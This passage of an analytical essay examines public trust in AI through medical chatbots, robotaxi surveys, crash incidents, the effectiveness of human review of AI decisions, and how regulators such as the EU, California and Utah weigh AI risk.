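Some people use a chatbot but don't want their doctor to use one. Voluntariness and perceived control would explain this well, since people can ignore a chatbot at home more easily than a hospital's software. On this account, they are consistent, because they object to losing control rather than to the software.

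Cost could explain the same behaviour even if patients have no special wish for control. Suppose a patient values a doctor's advice at $200 and a chatbot's at $120, but seeing the doctor costs $100 in fees and lost wages. The doctor's advice is then worth only $100 after costs, so the patient asks the chatbot. In hospital, the patient has already paid for the visit and prefers the doctor's advice, though their opinion of AI hasn't changed.

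People may also use AI because it is easier to access than a doctor. Someone who would have to wait three weeks for an appointment may otherwise use a search engine or spend the night worrying. Some people may also prefer not to describe an embarrassing symptom to a person, and Gelbrich and colleagues predicted that customers would mind chatbots less in embarrassing situations. A patient could use AI for any of these reasons while trusting doctors far more.

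Lack of access can't explain every use, though. In the Ohio State survey, 44% used AI to help explain test results or a diagnosis, and 20% used it to prepare for a medical appointment. Most of these people presumably had a professional they could ask. They may have wanted more control over the conversation, or more time than the doctor had. To test these explanations, researchers could compare people who can see a doctor free on the same day with people who can't. If cost and access are the main reasons, few people in the first group should make important decisions with a chatbot alone, whereas if control is the main reason, both groups should do so about equally often.

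People also used AI more for understanding a problem than for choosing what to do about it. 62% used it to help understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care, and 25% used it to compare treatments or help choose one. People could be more cautious about more serious decisions, but the difference could also arise because more people have symptoms than have a choice of treatments.

Ravi Tripathi, chief health informatics officer at Ohio State Wexner Medical Center, attributes the fall in support to the usual cycle of hype and disappointment, and expects support to recover within two to five years. The share of people who thought AI could make some health care processes more efficient also fell, from 64% to 55%, which fits disappointment better than fear. Tripathi is more worried about patients who follow AI advice without involving a doctor, because the AI lacks their medical history.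 People may be most comfortable with AI when they use it on their own, with nobody there to catch its mistakes.

### Riding in a driverless taxi

Robotaxis are a better test of behaviour than chatbots because passengers who choose to get in depend completely on the software to drive. In Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025), 56% of the 1,542 US adults surveyed said they were not very likely or not likely at all to try a self-driving taxi if one were available.

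According to UPI's *Gallup* (2026), 19% of Americans would want to own or lease a driverless car, the same share as in 2018. The share who think driverless cars are the safest option fell from 18% to 13%.

Batur and Pendyala, in *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. About 7% had ridden in a self-driving car, while 24.7% said they would feel comfortable riding in one alone. Most of those who were comfortable had therefore never ridden in one. Commercial services operated in only a handful of cities, so people in most of the country had no opportunity to ride and can't be counted as refusing.

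In the same survey, 22.0% of respondents were comfortable walking or cycling near a self-driving car, almost as many as were comfortable riding in one. This gives little support to a simple theory of voluntariness, under which people would be less comfortable as pedestrians because they don't choose to have a robotaxi drive past them. However, pedestrians also have more control than passengers, since they can step back from the kerb, and this could be hiding an effect of choice.

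Three quarters of respondents (74%) wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong, which robotaxi passengers can't do. The figures don't show whether people drop this demand when they need a ride, because all of the 7% who had ridden in one could have come from the 26% who didn't ask for manual control.

### Does riding change people's minds?

Companies would like to believe that a ride turns sceptics into supporters. Comparing riders with everyone else can't show this, because different kinds of people choose to ride. These are the shares of each group who had ridden in Batur and Pendyala's survey:

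| Group more likely to have ridden | Share | Group less likely to have ridden | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10.2% | Women | 4.1% |
| Aged 25 to 44 | 12.8% | Aged 65 and over | 1.1% |
| Graduate degree | 18.1% | Some college or associate degree | 3.1% |
| Highest-income households | 12.6% | Lowest-income households | 3.4% |

The groups more likely to have ridden in self-driving cars were also more comfortable with them. People with graduate degrees were roughly three times as likely to be comfortable as people with at most a high school education. Riding may have made some people comfortable, but people who were already comfortable had more reason to ride.

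Self-selection could make riders much more likely than non-riders to be comfortable, even if riding changed nobody's mind. Suppose 25% of adults were comfortable before anyone rode, and 20% of those comfortable adults took a ride, compared with 2.7% of other adults. Riders would then make up 7% of adults, as in the survey. About 71% of riders would be comfortable, compared with 22% of non-riders. A company could present this 49-point difference as proof that riding in its cars makes people comfortable, although the rides had no effect.

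Riding in a driverless car doesn't imply approval of the technology either. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* describes an analysis of survey answers from 4,631 US adults. People with more education and income, and those who knew more about driverless cars, were more willing to ride in them but also more likely to expect them to worsen inequality and disrupt jobs. Someone can therefore use robotaxis and still vote to restrict them.

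The ideal experiment would offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and later survey everyone, including those who turned the ride down. Comparing everyone who was offered a ride with everyone who wasn't would remove the effect of self-selection, because chance alone would decide who got the offer.

### San Francisco changes its mind

GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) offers imperfect evidence from San Francisco. It compares two polls in which the advocacy group asked voters whether the city should allow driverless cars to carry passengers. Support rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%. Strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%.

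These polls covered voters in general, so the rise can't simply reflect who chose to ride. It also doesn't seem to be part of a national trend, since Gallup found Americans no more interested in owning a driverless car than in 2018. The questions differ, so this comparison is rough. The most likely explanation is that living among the cars changed people's minds. That could include riding in one, watching them stop for pedestrians, or hearing about a friend's ride.

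GrowSF credits familiarity and the cars' safety record. When it asked supporters for their reasons, 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers, 16% said they were safer than ride-shares, and 18% mentioned reliable or efficient service. These answers fit the theory that people accept a machine once they believe it is safer than a person. But people are also good at finding respectable reasons for what they already like, and safety sounds like a better reason than not having to talk to a driver.

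In a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed emotions, according to Mass Transit. The drop from 67% to 42% needn't mean that support collapsed, because the Chronicle asked a different question and let people answer that they had mixed feelings. Someone who dislikes the extra traffic might still want the city to allow robotaxis.

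Politics also affected people's answers. Among self-described progressives, 25% were positive and 30% negative, while among moderates 54% were positive and 10% negative. Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's former transport chief, expected progressives to be more suspicious of any technology that threatens jobs. Drivers' unions have lobbied for tighter rules. Living among the cars can teach people how safe the cars are, but it won't reassure taxi drivers who fear being replaced.

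The San Francisco polls seem to contradict Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants turned against an algorithm after watching it work. The difference may be in how often people saw mistakes. The business school model was wrong by 23 percentiles on average, and participants saw it miss repeatedly because they received the correct answer after every forecast. Robotaxi passengers usually arrive without seeing a mistake. If people lose trust because they see errors, and not simply because they gain experience, then familiarity should increase trust in machines that rarely fail and reduce it in machines that fail often and obviously.

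This would make surgical software a difficult case, because patients seldom see it make hundreds of good decisions but might well hear about a bad one.

### When an accident is a warning

Paul Slovic argued in his 1987 article *Perception of Risk* that an accident's effect depends on both the harm it does and what people think it reveals about the future, which he called its signal value. A train crash may kill many people but cause little wider alarm, because people know roughly how trains work and how often they crash. A much smaller accident with an unfamiliar technology can frighten a whole country if people take it as a sign that nobody fully understands the technology and that worse accidents will follow. Slovic's example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody but led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear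 power.

If this applies to AI, people should react more strongly to a robotaxi accident than to a similar accident with a human driver, and the accident should make them doubt robotaxis in general. The effect should be strongest where people know the technology least.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and the company soon stopped driverless operations across the United States. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

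The suspension reflects both alarm about the machine and distrust of its operator. The alarm fits the idea of signal value, since a human driver had hit the woman first and fled, yet nobody took that as a reason to suspend human driving. California's regulators also accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging, which they had reason to punish whether the technology was new or old.

Public opinion fits the theory less well. GrowSF polled support for robotaxis in the month before the crash and again 21 months after it, and support was 23 points higher in the second poll. Support may have fallen after the crash and then recovered, or it might have risen even further without the crash. But the polls do rule out a lasting collapse in support in the city where the crash happened.

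San Franciscans may have taken the crash as a warning about Cruise rather than about driverless cars. Waymo kept operating, and by 2025 most respondents were probably thinking of its cars. In that case, support may have risen partly because a company people trusted less had left. This is compatible with Slovic's theory, because people who see two companies' cars every day have more evidence to judge by than people who only see a crash on the news. The theory would then predict more lasting damage to public support outside San Francisco. The national fall in the share of people who think driverless cars are safest is consistent with that, but it covers seven years and could have many other causes.

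Waymo's own failures have not turned San Francisco against it either. During power cuts in December 2025, hundreds of its cars stopped in intersections because they couldn't navigate them without working traffic lights. In 2026 the company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and a creek swept it away. The Chronicle poll, taken after both events, still found more than twice as many positive answers as negative ones. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, though, it can't show how much support Waymo lost.

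The incidents in which Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses are a purer test of signal value in one respect. The company reported no collisions, so any reaction must be to what might happen rather than to harm already done. By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases and asked Waymo to suspend its service while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo recalled the software the next month. But officials' concern isn't the same as public opinion. A fair test of public opinion would need polls in Austin and a similar city before and after the incidents.

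A strong reaction to one such incident can be reasonable. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 1% chance that the software has a fault that makes cars pass one in ten stopped buses, and that without the fault they pass one in 1,000. The parent then watches a robotaxi approach a stopped bus and drive past it. The probability of a fault rises from 1% to about 50% (0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.00099)). The company's other cars run the same software, so the parent has learned something about all of them, whereas a human driver passing a stopped bus is mostly evidence about that driver.

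Copies of a program share the same faults, so one failure by a machine can justify more concern than the same failure by a person. Incidents continued after Waymo said it had installed an update, which was even more worrying because it also gave parents a reason to doubt that the company could fix the fault.

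## Does giving a human the final say close the gap?

If people worry that a machine will repeat its mistakes, an obvious remedy is to have a person check each decision. Most people choose an arrangement like this when a poll offers it, as did nearly all of the people Bigman and Gray asked about Jason's operation. Human review might improve the decisions as well as make people more willing to accept them. But a reviewer can reassure patients without preventing any errors, and a hospital can't detect this by surveying patients alone.

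### A little control goes a long way

People who refuse to hand a task over completely may still use an algorithm they can adjust. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict 20 real high school students' percentile scores on a maths test. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model, but they knew it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

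Only 32% chose the model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. This rose to 76% if they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% if they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

The amount of control made surprisingly little difference. In a second experiment, with 816 online workers, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% chose it, and with a limit of 2 percentiles, 68% did. A change of 2 percentiles can do little to correct an error of 17.5, so people probably didn't want the adjustment mainly to make the forecasts more accurate.

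Small adjustments also did little harm to accuracy. In the second round of a third experiment, people who could move the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as people who used the model unchanged (18.2). People who could change the forecasts freely were off by 20.3, and people who relied on themselves by 24.5. Participants had chosen their method from the options offered, so some of these differences may reflect who chose each method. In the first round, where methods were assigned at random, people with the 10-percentile limit were about as satisfied as people with no limit.

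People also want control over forecasts made by other people. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants were more willing to use a previous participant's forecasts if they could change them.

Like the earlier forecasting experiments, these explain a doctor's choices better than a patient's, since the patient doesn't adjust the software's output. Still, patients do seem to care whether a doctor has control. In both Longoni and colleagues' experiments and the Chinese one, people accepted AI more readily when a doctor stayed in charge.

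People also distinguish between kinds of human control, and many apparently want a person to decide, not just supervise. In the 2023 survey by Baumann and colleagues, about 41% of choices were for a person deciding with help from AI, compared with 26% for AI deciding while a person checks and can intervene.

### Better than a person, worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

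The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from a single study:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
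| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one is unlikely to notice when the AI gets one wrong.

Supporters and critics of human review can therefore both cite the hotel result. A website that employs people to spot fakes would raise its accuracy from 55% to 69% by giving them the AI, but one that uses the AI alone would lower its accuracy from 73% to 69% by adding people. Likewise, the value of human review in a hospital depends on whether the hospital would otherwise rely on the doctor alone or the software alone.

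The averages may underestimate what experienced reviewers can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only 10 of the 74 published studies told participants the right answers as they went along. When people saw the AI's explanations but no right answers, the human–AI combination did clearly worse than the better partner alone (by 0.31 standard deviations). When people saw both, it tended to do better (by 0.30), though the margin of error included zero. None of the studies varied this feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

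If feedback matters, review will work worst where reviewers never learn how things turned out. A radiologist may hear a month later that a biopsy found cancer, but a parole board that follows the software's advice to keep someone in prison never finds out whether that person would have reoffended.

### Doctors with and without AI

Recent medical trials mostly follow the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to a language model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues customised a model to collaborate with doctors and offered it as either a first or a second opinion. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists,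 difficult written cases and let them list three possible diagnoses. The trials scored answers differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors alone |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The AI alone scored highest in every trial. In the kidney trial, the doctors lost accuracy by keeping wrong answers when the AI's suggestion was right. This situation arose in 178 answers, of which the doctors corrected 85 and left 93 wrong. Bad suggestions rarely misled them, changing only one of 69 initially right answers to a wrong one.

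In the same trial, the doctors with AI were only 25% accurate before they saw its suggestions, compared with 37% for the doctors who had no AI. The difference may be chance, but doctors who know a suggestion is coming may also try less hard. If so, some of the later improvement only made up for the lost effort.

These trials don't show that hospitals could do without doctors. Each written case describes one illness tidily, whereas real patients forget symptoms and bring old test results from elsewhere. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat clinicians in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was realistic and the clinicians were experienced. The meta-analysis suggests that when the doctor is better than the software, the two together will do best.

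A trial with real patients' records gives a better idea of what a reviewer can add. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, had general cardiologists assess 107 people who might have inherited heart disease. Assessments contained clinically significant errors in 24.3% of cases when cardiologists worked alone and in 13.1% when they had access to AI. In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists noticed that the AI had probably invented something clinically important. In one case, the AI reported an abnormality of the heart muscle that appeared nowhere in the scans. It withdrew the claim when a cardiologist questioned it, but without a reviewer the false finding would have stayed in the assessment.

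### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may find it hard to think independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms next to suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the later ones.

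But agreeing with a wrong machine doesn't always mean deferring to it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors questioned simulated patients. (One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the AI assistant.) When the AI was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave a matching diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who couldn't see it, and the difference could be chance. Some cases mislead doctors and software alike, and even an attentive reviewer won't catch an error they would have made themselves.

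Other reviewers give AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study of 227 radiologists in which the AI was better than most of them. Using it did not make them more accurate on average, because they underrated its advice. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would help the radiologists who followed bad suggestions but harm those who ignored good ones.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight that lawmakers assume they can. He also thinks the policies do harm, because having a reviewer creates a false sense of security and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm. He would instead require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that reviewers can oversee it.

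The evidence supports Green's demand for proof more than general pessimism about reviewers. The cardiologists caught invented findings, and people identifying birds improved on the AI by 17 points. But an agency can't assume that its own staff resemble the cardiologists more than the people who were fooled by hotel reviews.

### How a skilled reviewer can add mistakes

Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer overrides 40% of the wrong outputs, which corrects 20 of them, but also overrides 4% of the 950 correct outputs, which creates 38 new errors. The total rises from 50 to 68:

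**50 − (0.40 × 50) + (0.04 × 950) = 68**

This reviewer is skilled enough to be ten times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. But there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so most of the overrides are still mistakes. To reduce the total number of errors, the reviewer would have to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one.

The same reviewer would be useful if the software were less accurate. If it got 200 of the 1,000 cases wrong, the reviewer would correct 80 and spoil 32, and total errors would fall from 200 to 152. With these override rates, review stops helping once the software's error rate drops below about 9%. A hospital could therefore introduce review when it reduces errors, switch to more accurate software a year later, and end up with a reviewer who introduces more errors than they correct.

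Counting all errors equally can be misleading, though. If the 20 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 38 new ones were unnecessary repeat scans, most patients would want the human reviewer.

One solution is to give reviewers fewer cases. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School proposed letting AI read the scans it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians. Suppose the software in the example flags 100 cases as uncertain, and these contain 30 of its 50 errors. If the reviewer checks only those 100 cases and not the other 900, with the same override rates, they correct 12 errors and create about 3, so the total falls to about 41.

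Another solution is to have people and AI judge each case separately, then combine their answers by a rule. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because the two tend to make different errors. This could give people who ask for "both" the accuracy they may want. But it leaves no doctor with the final say, and most of the hospital patients who wanted both wanted the doctor to have it.

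### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI tools for judges count as high-risk, while a citizen's use of a chatbot for legal questions doesn't. The law makes roughly the same distinction as someone who will consult a program at home but doesn't want it used on them.

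These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and the courts, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act doesn't set the share of errors an overseer must catch. Baumann and colleagues also point out that European law describes oversight only in general terms. A company could satisfy Article 14 with a doctor who decides after reading the software's advice, or with one who watches the software decide and can stop it. The Swiss respondents clearly preferred the first arrangement, though.

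An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them (Article 22). Explicit consent is one exception, but a person who has consented can still ask for a human to intervene. Companies could try to avoid this rule by adding an employee who approves everything, so regulators' guidance says that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

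Since January 2025, California law has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Arizona passed a similar law in 2025. These laws still let software approve care by itself, which makes them better designed than a general requirement for human review. When a clinician checks only proposed denials, a mistaken override can't deprive a patient of necessary treatment, though it may lead to treatment they didn't need.

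However, a reviewer's licence doesn't guarantee that they will examine each case carefully. Doctors at the insurer Cigna formally had the final say over each denial, but in 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that they had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

### Review that changes outcomes and review that only reassures

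A doctor who approves everything leaves all 50 errors in place. The review may still have some value, because patients have someone to question and hold responsible. But if patients accept the software because they think the doctor is catching its mistakes, their acceptance is based on a false belief.

Hospitals can test whether a doctor's review catches the software's errors. They could record the software's output and the doctor's decision separately, follow up the cases where the two differ, and count how often the doctor was right. They could also add practice cases with deliberate errors to check whether doctors are paying attention. A low override rate alone proves little, because it could mean that the software is excellent or that doctors are approving its output without checking it.

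Pollsters could use the same distinction to learn why people want a human to decide. They could tell half of their respondents that a doctor's review raises the software's errors from 50 to 68 per 1,000 cases, and tell the other half that it lowers them from 50 to 41. If support for review were far lower in the first group, people mainly want accuracy. If support were about the same in both groups, and people believed the figures, they must value having a human decide for some other reason.

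### Utah's staged alternative

Utah is testing a system in which human review decreases as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, it allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it makes them, and after that checks only a weekly sample. The AI has the final say from the second stage on, although it can choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

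In the first stage, the reviewing physician can stop a bad prescription. The review also produces a record of how often a physician disagrees with the software. That record would be more reliable if the physician chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. Otherwise, the physician may approve the AI's mistakes, as the radiologists did when they followed wrong suggestions, and the software would look better than it is.

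A perfect record over 100 patients would be weaker evidence than it sounds. An AI that made a serious mistake with 3% of patients would still have about a 5% chance of making none in the first 100 (0.97 to the power 100). By the same reasoning, 500 patients without a serious mistake would let us rule out error rates above about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, where a typical mistake causes a rash or a few wasted weeks.

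Checking a sample of prescriptions can reveal a fault that affects many patients, but it can't protect each one. An earlier Utah pilot lets Doctronic's software renew prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Suppose such a program issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and a fault makes five of them dangerous. A 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five (1 − 0.9⁵). Over four weeks, the chance of including at least one of the 20 dangerous prescriptions is 88%. The physician would probably discover the fault within a month, but by then most of those 20 patients would have received their prescriptions.

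Not all doctors have welcomed this approach. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Bressman's *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) called the state's method "a flawed regulatory playbook". The renewals continued, and the pilot covered 191 drugs by its seventh month, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

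The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets Nolla operate for only 12 months, states that this permission is not an endorsement, and preserves patients' right to seek legal remedies if they are physically harmed. Patients therefore still have someone to hold responsible after the physician stops approving each prescription.

Even if many people sign up for the pilot, that will be weak evidence that they would let software decide on surgery. Customers choose the service, can throw the cream away, and have little to fear from it. The staged method would also be much slower for operations. To rule out a fatal error rate above one in 1,000, a hospital would need about 3,000 consecutive cases without such an error. At 300 operations a year, a surgeon would have to approve every decision for ten years, and a software update could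 make the earlier cases weak evidence of how safe the new version is.

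## Should safety rules follow public perceptions of risk?

Suppose a self-driving car is twice as safe as human drivers, but the public wants it to be five times as safe before the government allows it on the road. If human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, replacing them all with this car would cut deaths to 500, but the public's standard allows only 200. A regulator can either keep the more dangerous human drivers on the road until the car improves, or allow the car now and expose people to a risk they have said they won't accept.

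### The case for counting harm

In *Risk Within Reason*, the economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) argued that governments should judge safety policies by their expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. They thought society manages risk badly by this test. It spends heavily on small but vivid dangers and regulates new technologies more strictly than old ones, while doing too little about familiar dangers such as driving. As a result, people pay higher prices and still face greater risks.

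Regulators can share this bias. Zeckhauser and Viscusi thought the US Food and Drug Administration worried more about approving a harmful drug than about missing the benefits of a good one, partly because the harm from a bad drug is easier to observe. The car's harm is also easier to observe than its benefit, since newspapers can name everyone it kills but nobody can identify the 500 people a year it would have saved.

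On this view, the regulator should approve the car. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues that governments should respond to people's values but not to their factual mistakes.

Part of the public's demand for safety could come from a factual mistake. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a survey that asked 1,000 people in the UK how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, but the official figure was 29,711. Someone who believed the average guess and wanted automated cars to be twice as safe as human drivers would set a limit of about 5,700 casualties, which would actually require cars about five times as safe.

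This can't explain the four-to-five-times ratio from China and South Korea, because participants there read the real statistics first. But Zeckhauser and Viscusi also point out that people find it very hard to tell a risk of one in 10 million from one in 100,000, which may have inflated the ratio.

But expected utility includes more than the number of deaths. Zeckhauser and Viscusi accept that people are better off when they feel an agency is protecting them, and that a belief that the government tolerates dangers can do more damage than the dangers do. They also warn against dismissing differences in taste as irrationality. An economist could therefore count the public's fear of the car as a harm, but would still approve the car if the lives saved outweighed that harm.

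### What a death count leaves out

Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* that the public's idea of risk is richer than the experts'. Experts tend to use "risk" to mean expected deaths, while other people also care about catastrophe, control and fairness. Slovic considered these concerns legitimate.

Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, turned this kind of concern into a rule that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a technology can pass if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. Fischhoff compares a worker who chooses to live beside a factory for the cheap housing with a child whose parents couldn't afford to leave when the factory arrived. A limit on each person's risk treats the two alike, although only the worker chose the risk and gets something in return.

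Whether the car passes Fischhoff's test depends on who dies. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people who die each year are in vehicles and 400 are walking or cycling. If the car cuts deaths in vehicles to 50 but raises deaths among pedestrians and cyclists to 450, it is still twice as safe overall. But the 50 extra deaths are among people who never agreed to share the road with it, so a pedestrian could reasonably object even after seeing the total. This objection would not apply if deaths halved in both groups.

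Taken literally, the rule gives everyone a veto. Human driving might fail it too, because drivers endanger cyclists who rarely use a car. Fischhoff wanted a workable compromise. Supporters of a technology that failed the test would have to offer the people who lose out a better bargain or show why the technology deserved an exception, and opponents of one that passed would have to explain why it should meet a stricter standard.

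The two sides are closer than they first appear. Zeckhauser and Viscusi ask what people would choose if they knew the risks and had time to think, while Fischhoff asks which trade-offs people would accept if they understood the risks, the benefits and their own attitudes. Neither would write "five times as safe" into law just because shoppers' answers implied it. They still disagree about whether a large total benefit can justify making some people worse off, and Fischhoff gives more weight to how the decision is made.

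Ordinary people can also notice risks that experts overlook. Kieslich and colleagues had 488 Germans read about a tenant and a landlord who each consulted an AI before another AI settled their case without a judge. They identified 17 kinds of risk in the consultation alone, such as getting misleading advice after telling the AI only one side of the story. European law makes companies largely responsible for assessing their own systems and doesn't require them to ask the people affected.

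On a scale from 1 to 5, these respondents agreed about equally that the benefits outweighed the risks for an AI that settled the rental dispute (3.28) and for one that only gave advice (3.29), so they weren't simply afraid of letting AI decide. A rental dispute has lower stakes than parole, but the result is another exception to the usual gap between the two roles.

### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, built a model to estimate how many people would die if governments waited for safer cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios for the United States:

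| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later safety | About 90% safer by 2035 | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting results in about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison, even though people adopt the safer cars faster. Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios. Launching early saved more lives in the near term in most of them and in the long term in all of them, although RAND notes that the long-term difference was sometimes small. The late launches in the full study required cars to be 75% or 90% safer than the average driver, or four or ten times as safe, so a demand for cars that are five times as safe falls within that range.

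The results depend on what the user assumes. According to RAND, the inputs include how much people will drive, how quickly they will adopt the cars, how safe ordinary cars will become and whether owners can upgrade older self-driving ones. Kalra and Groves also expected self-driving cars to improve faster the more they drove on public roads. If companies could learn as much from simulations and small test fleets, early launch would have less of an advantage. (Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving vehicle company, Nuro, at the time. RAND says this had no influence on the report.)

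Whether a car that is safer than the average driver reduces crashes also depends on who switches to it. In the earlier example of ten drivers, nine sober ones had one crash each and a drunk one had 11, for an average of two. A car 10% safer than average would have 1.8 crashes. If all ten drivers switched, crashes would fall from 20 to 18, but if only the nine sober drivers did, crashes would rise to about 27. A car twice as safe as average would have one crash, so no sober driver would be worse off in it. The case for launching early is therefore stronger for a car that is twice as safe as average than for one that is only 10% safer.

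### When an early accident delays everyone

Kalra herself gave the main objection to launching as soon as possible. A crash by a fairly safe car could provoke a backlash that "could grind the industry to a halt", and this might lead to more deaths than waiting would. She thought the right time to launch was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

We can estimate how likely a backlash would have to be. Return to the country with 1,000 deaths a year, and suppose the car will be five times as safe in ten years whether or not it launches now. Suppose also that it replaces every human driver as soon as it launches. Over 30 years, these are the total deaths:

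- **Launch now, with no backlash:** (10 × 500) + (20 × 200) = 9,000
- **Wait ten years:** (10 × 1,000) + (20 × 200) = 14,000
- **Launch now, then a 20-year ban after the first year:** 500 + (20 × 1,000) + (9 × 200) = 22,300

Launching now is better on average unless the chance of such a ban is above about 38% (5,000 ÷ 13,300). If the ban would last nine years or less, launching now is better even if the ban is certain, because the country would otherwise spend most of that time waiting to launch.

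This calculation slightly favours waiting, because it assumes a safer car would never provoke a backlash. A car five times as safe would still kill 200 people a year here, and any of those deaths could cause public anger. The aftermath of the Cruise crash in San Francisco also suggests a 20-year national ban is unlikely. But nobody died in that crash, so it may be a poor guide to what would happen if a robotaxi killed several children.

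### The standard Britain has chosen

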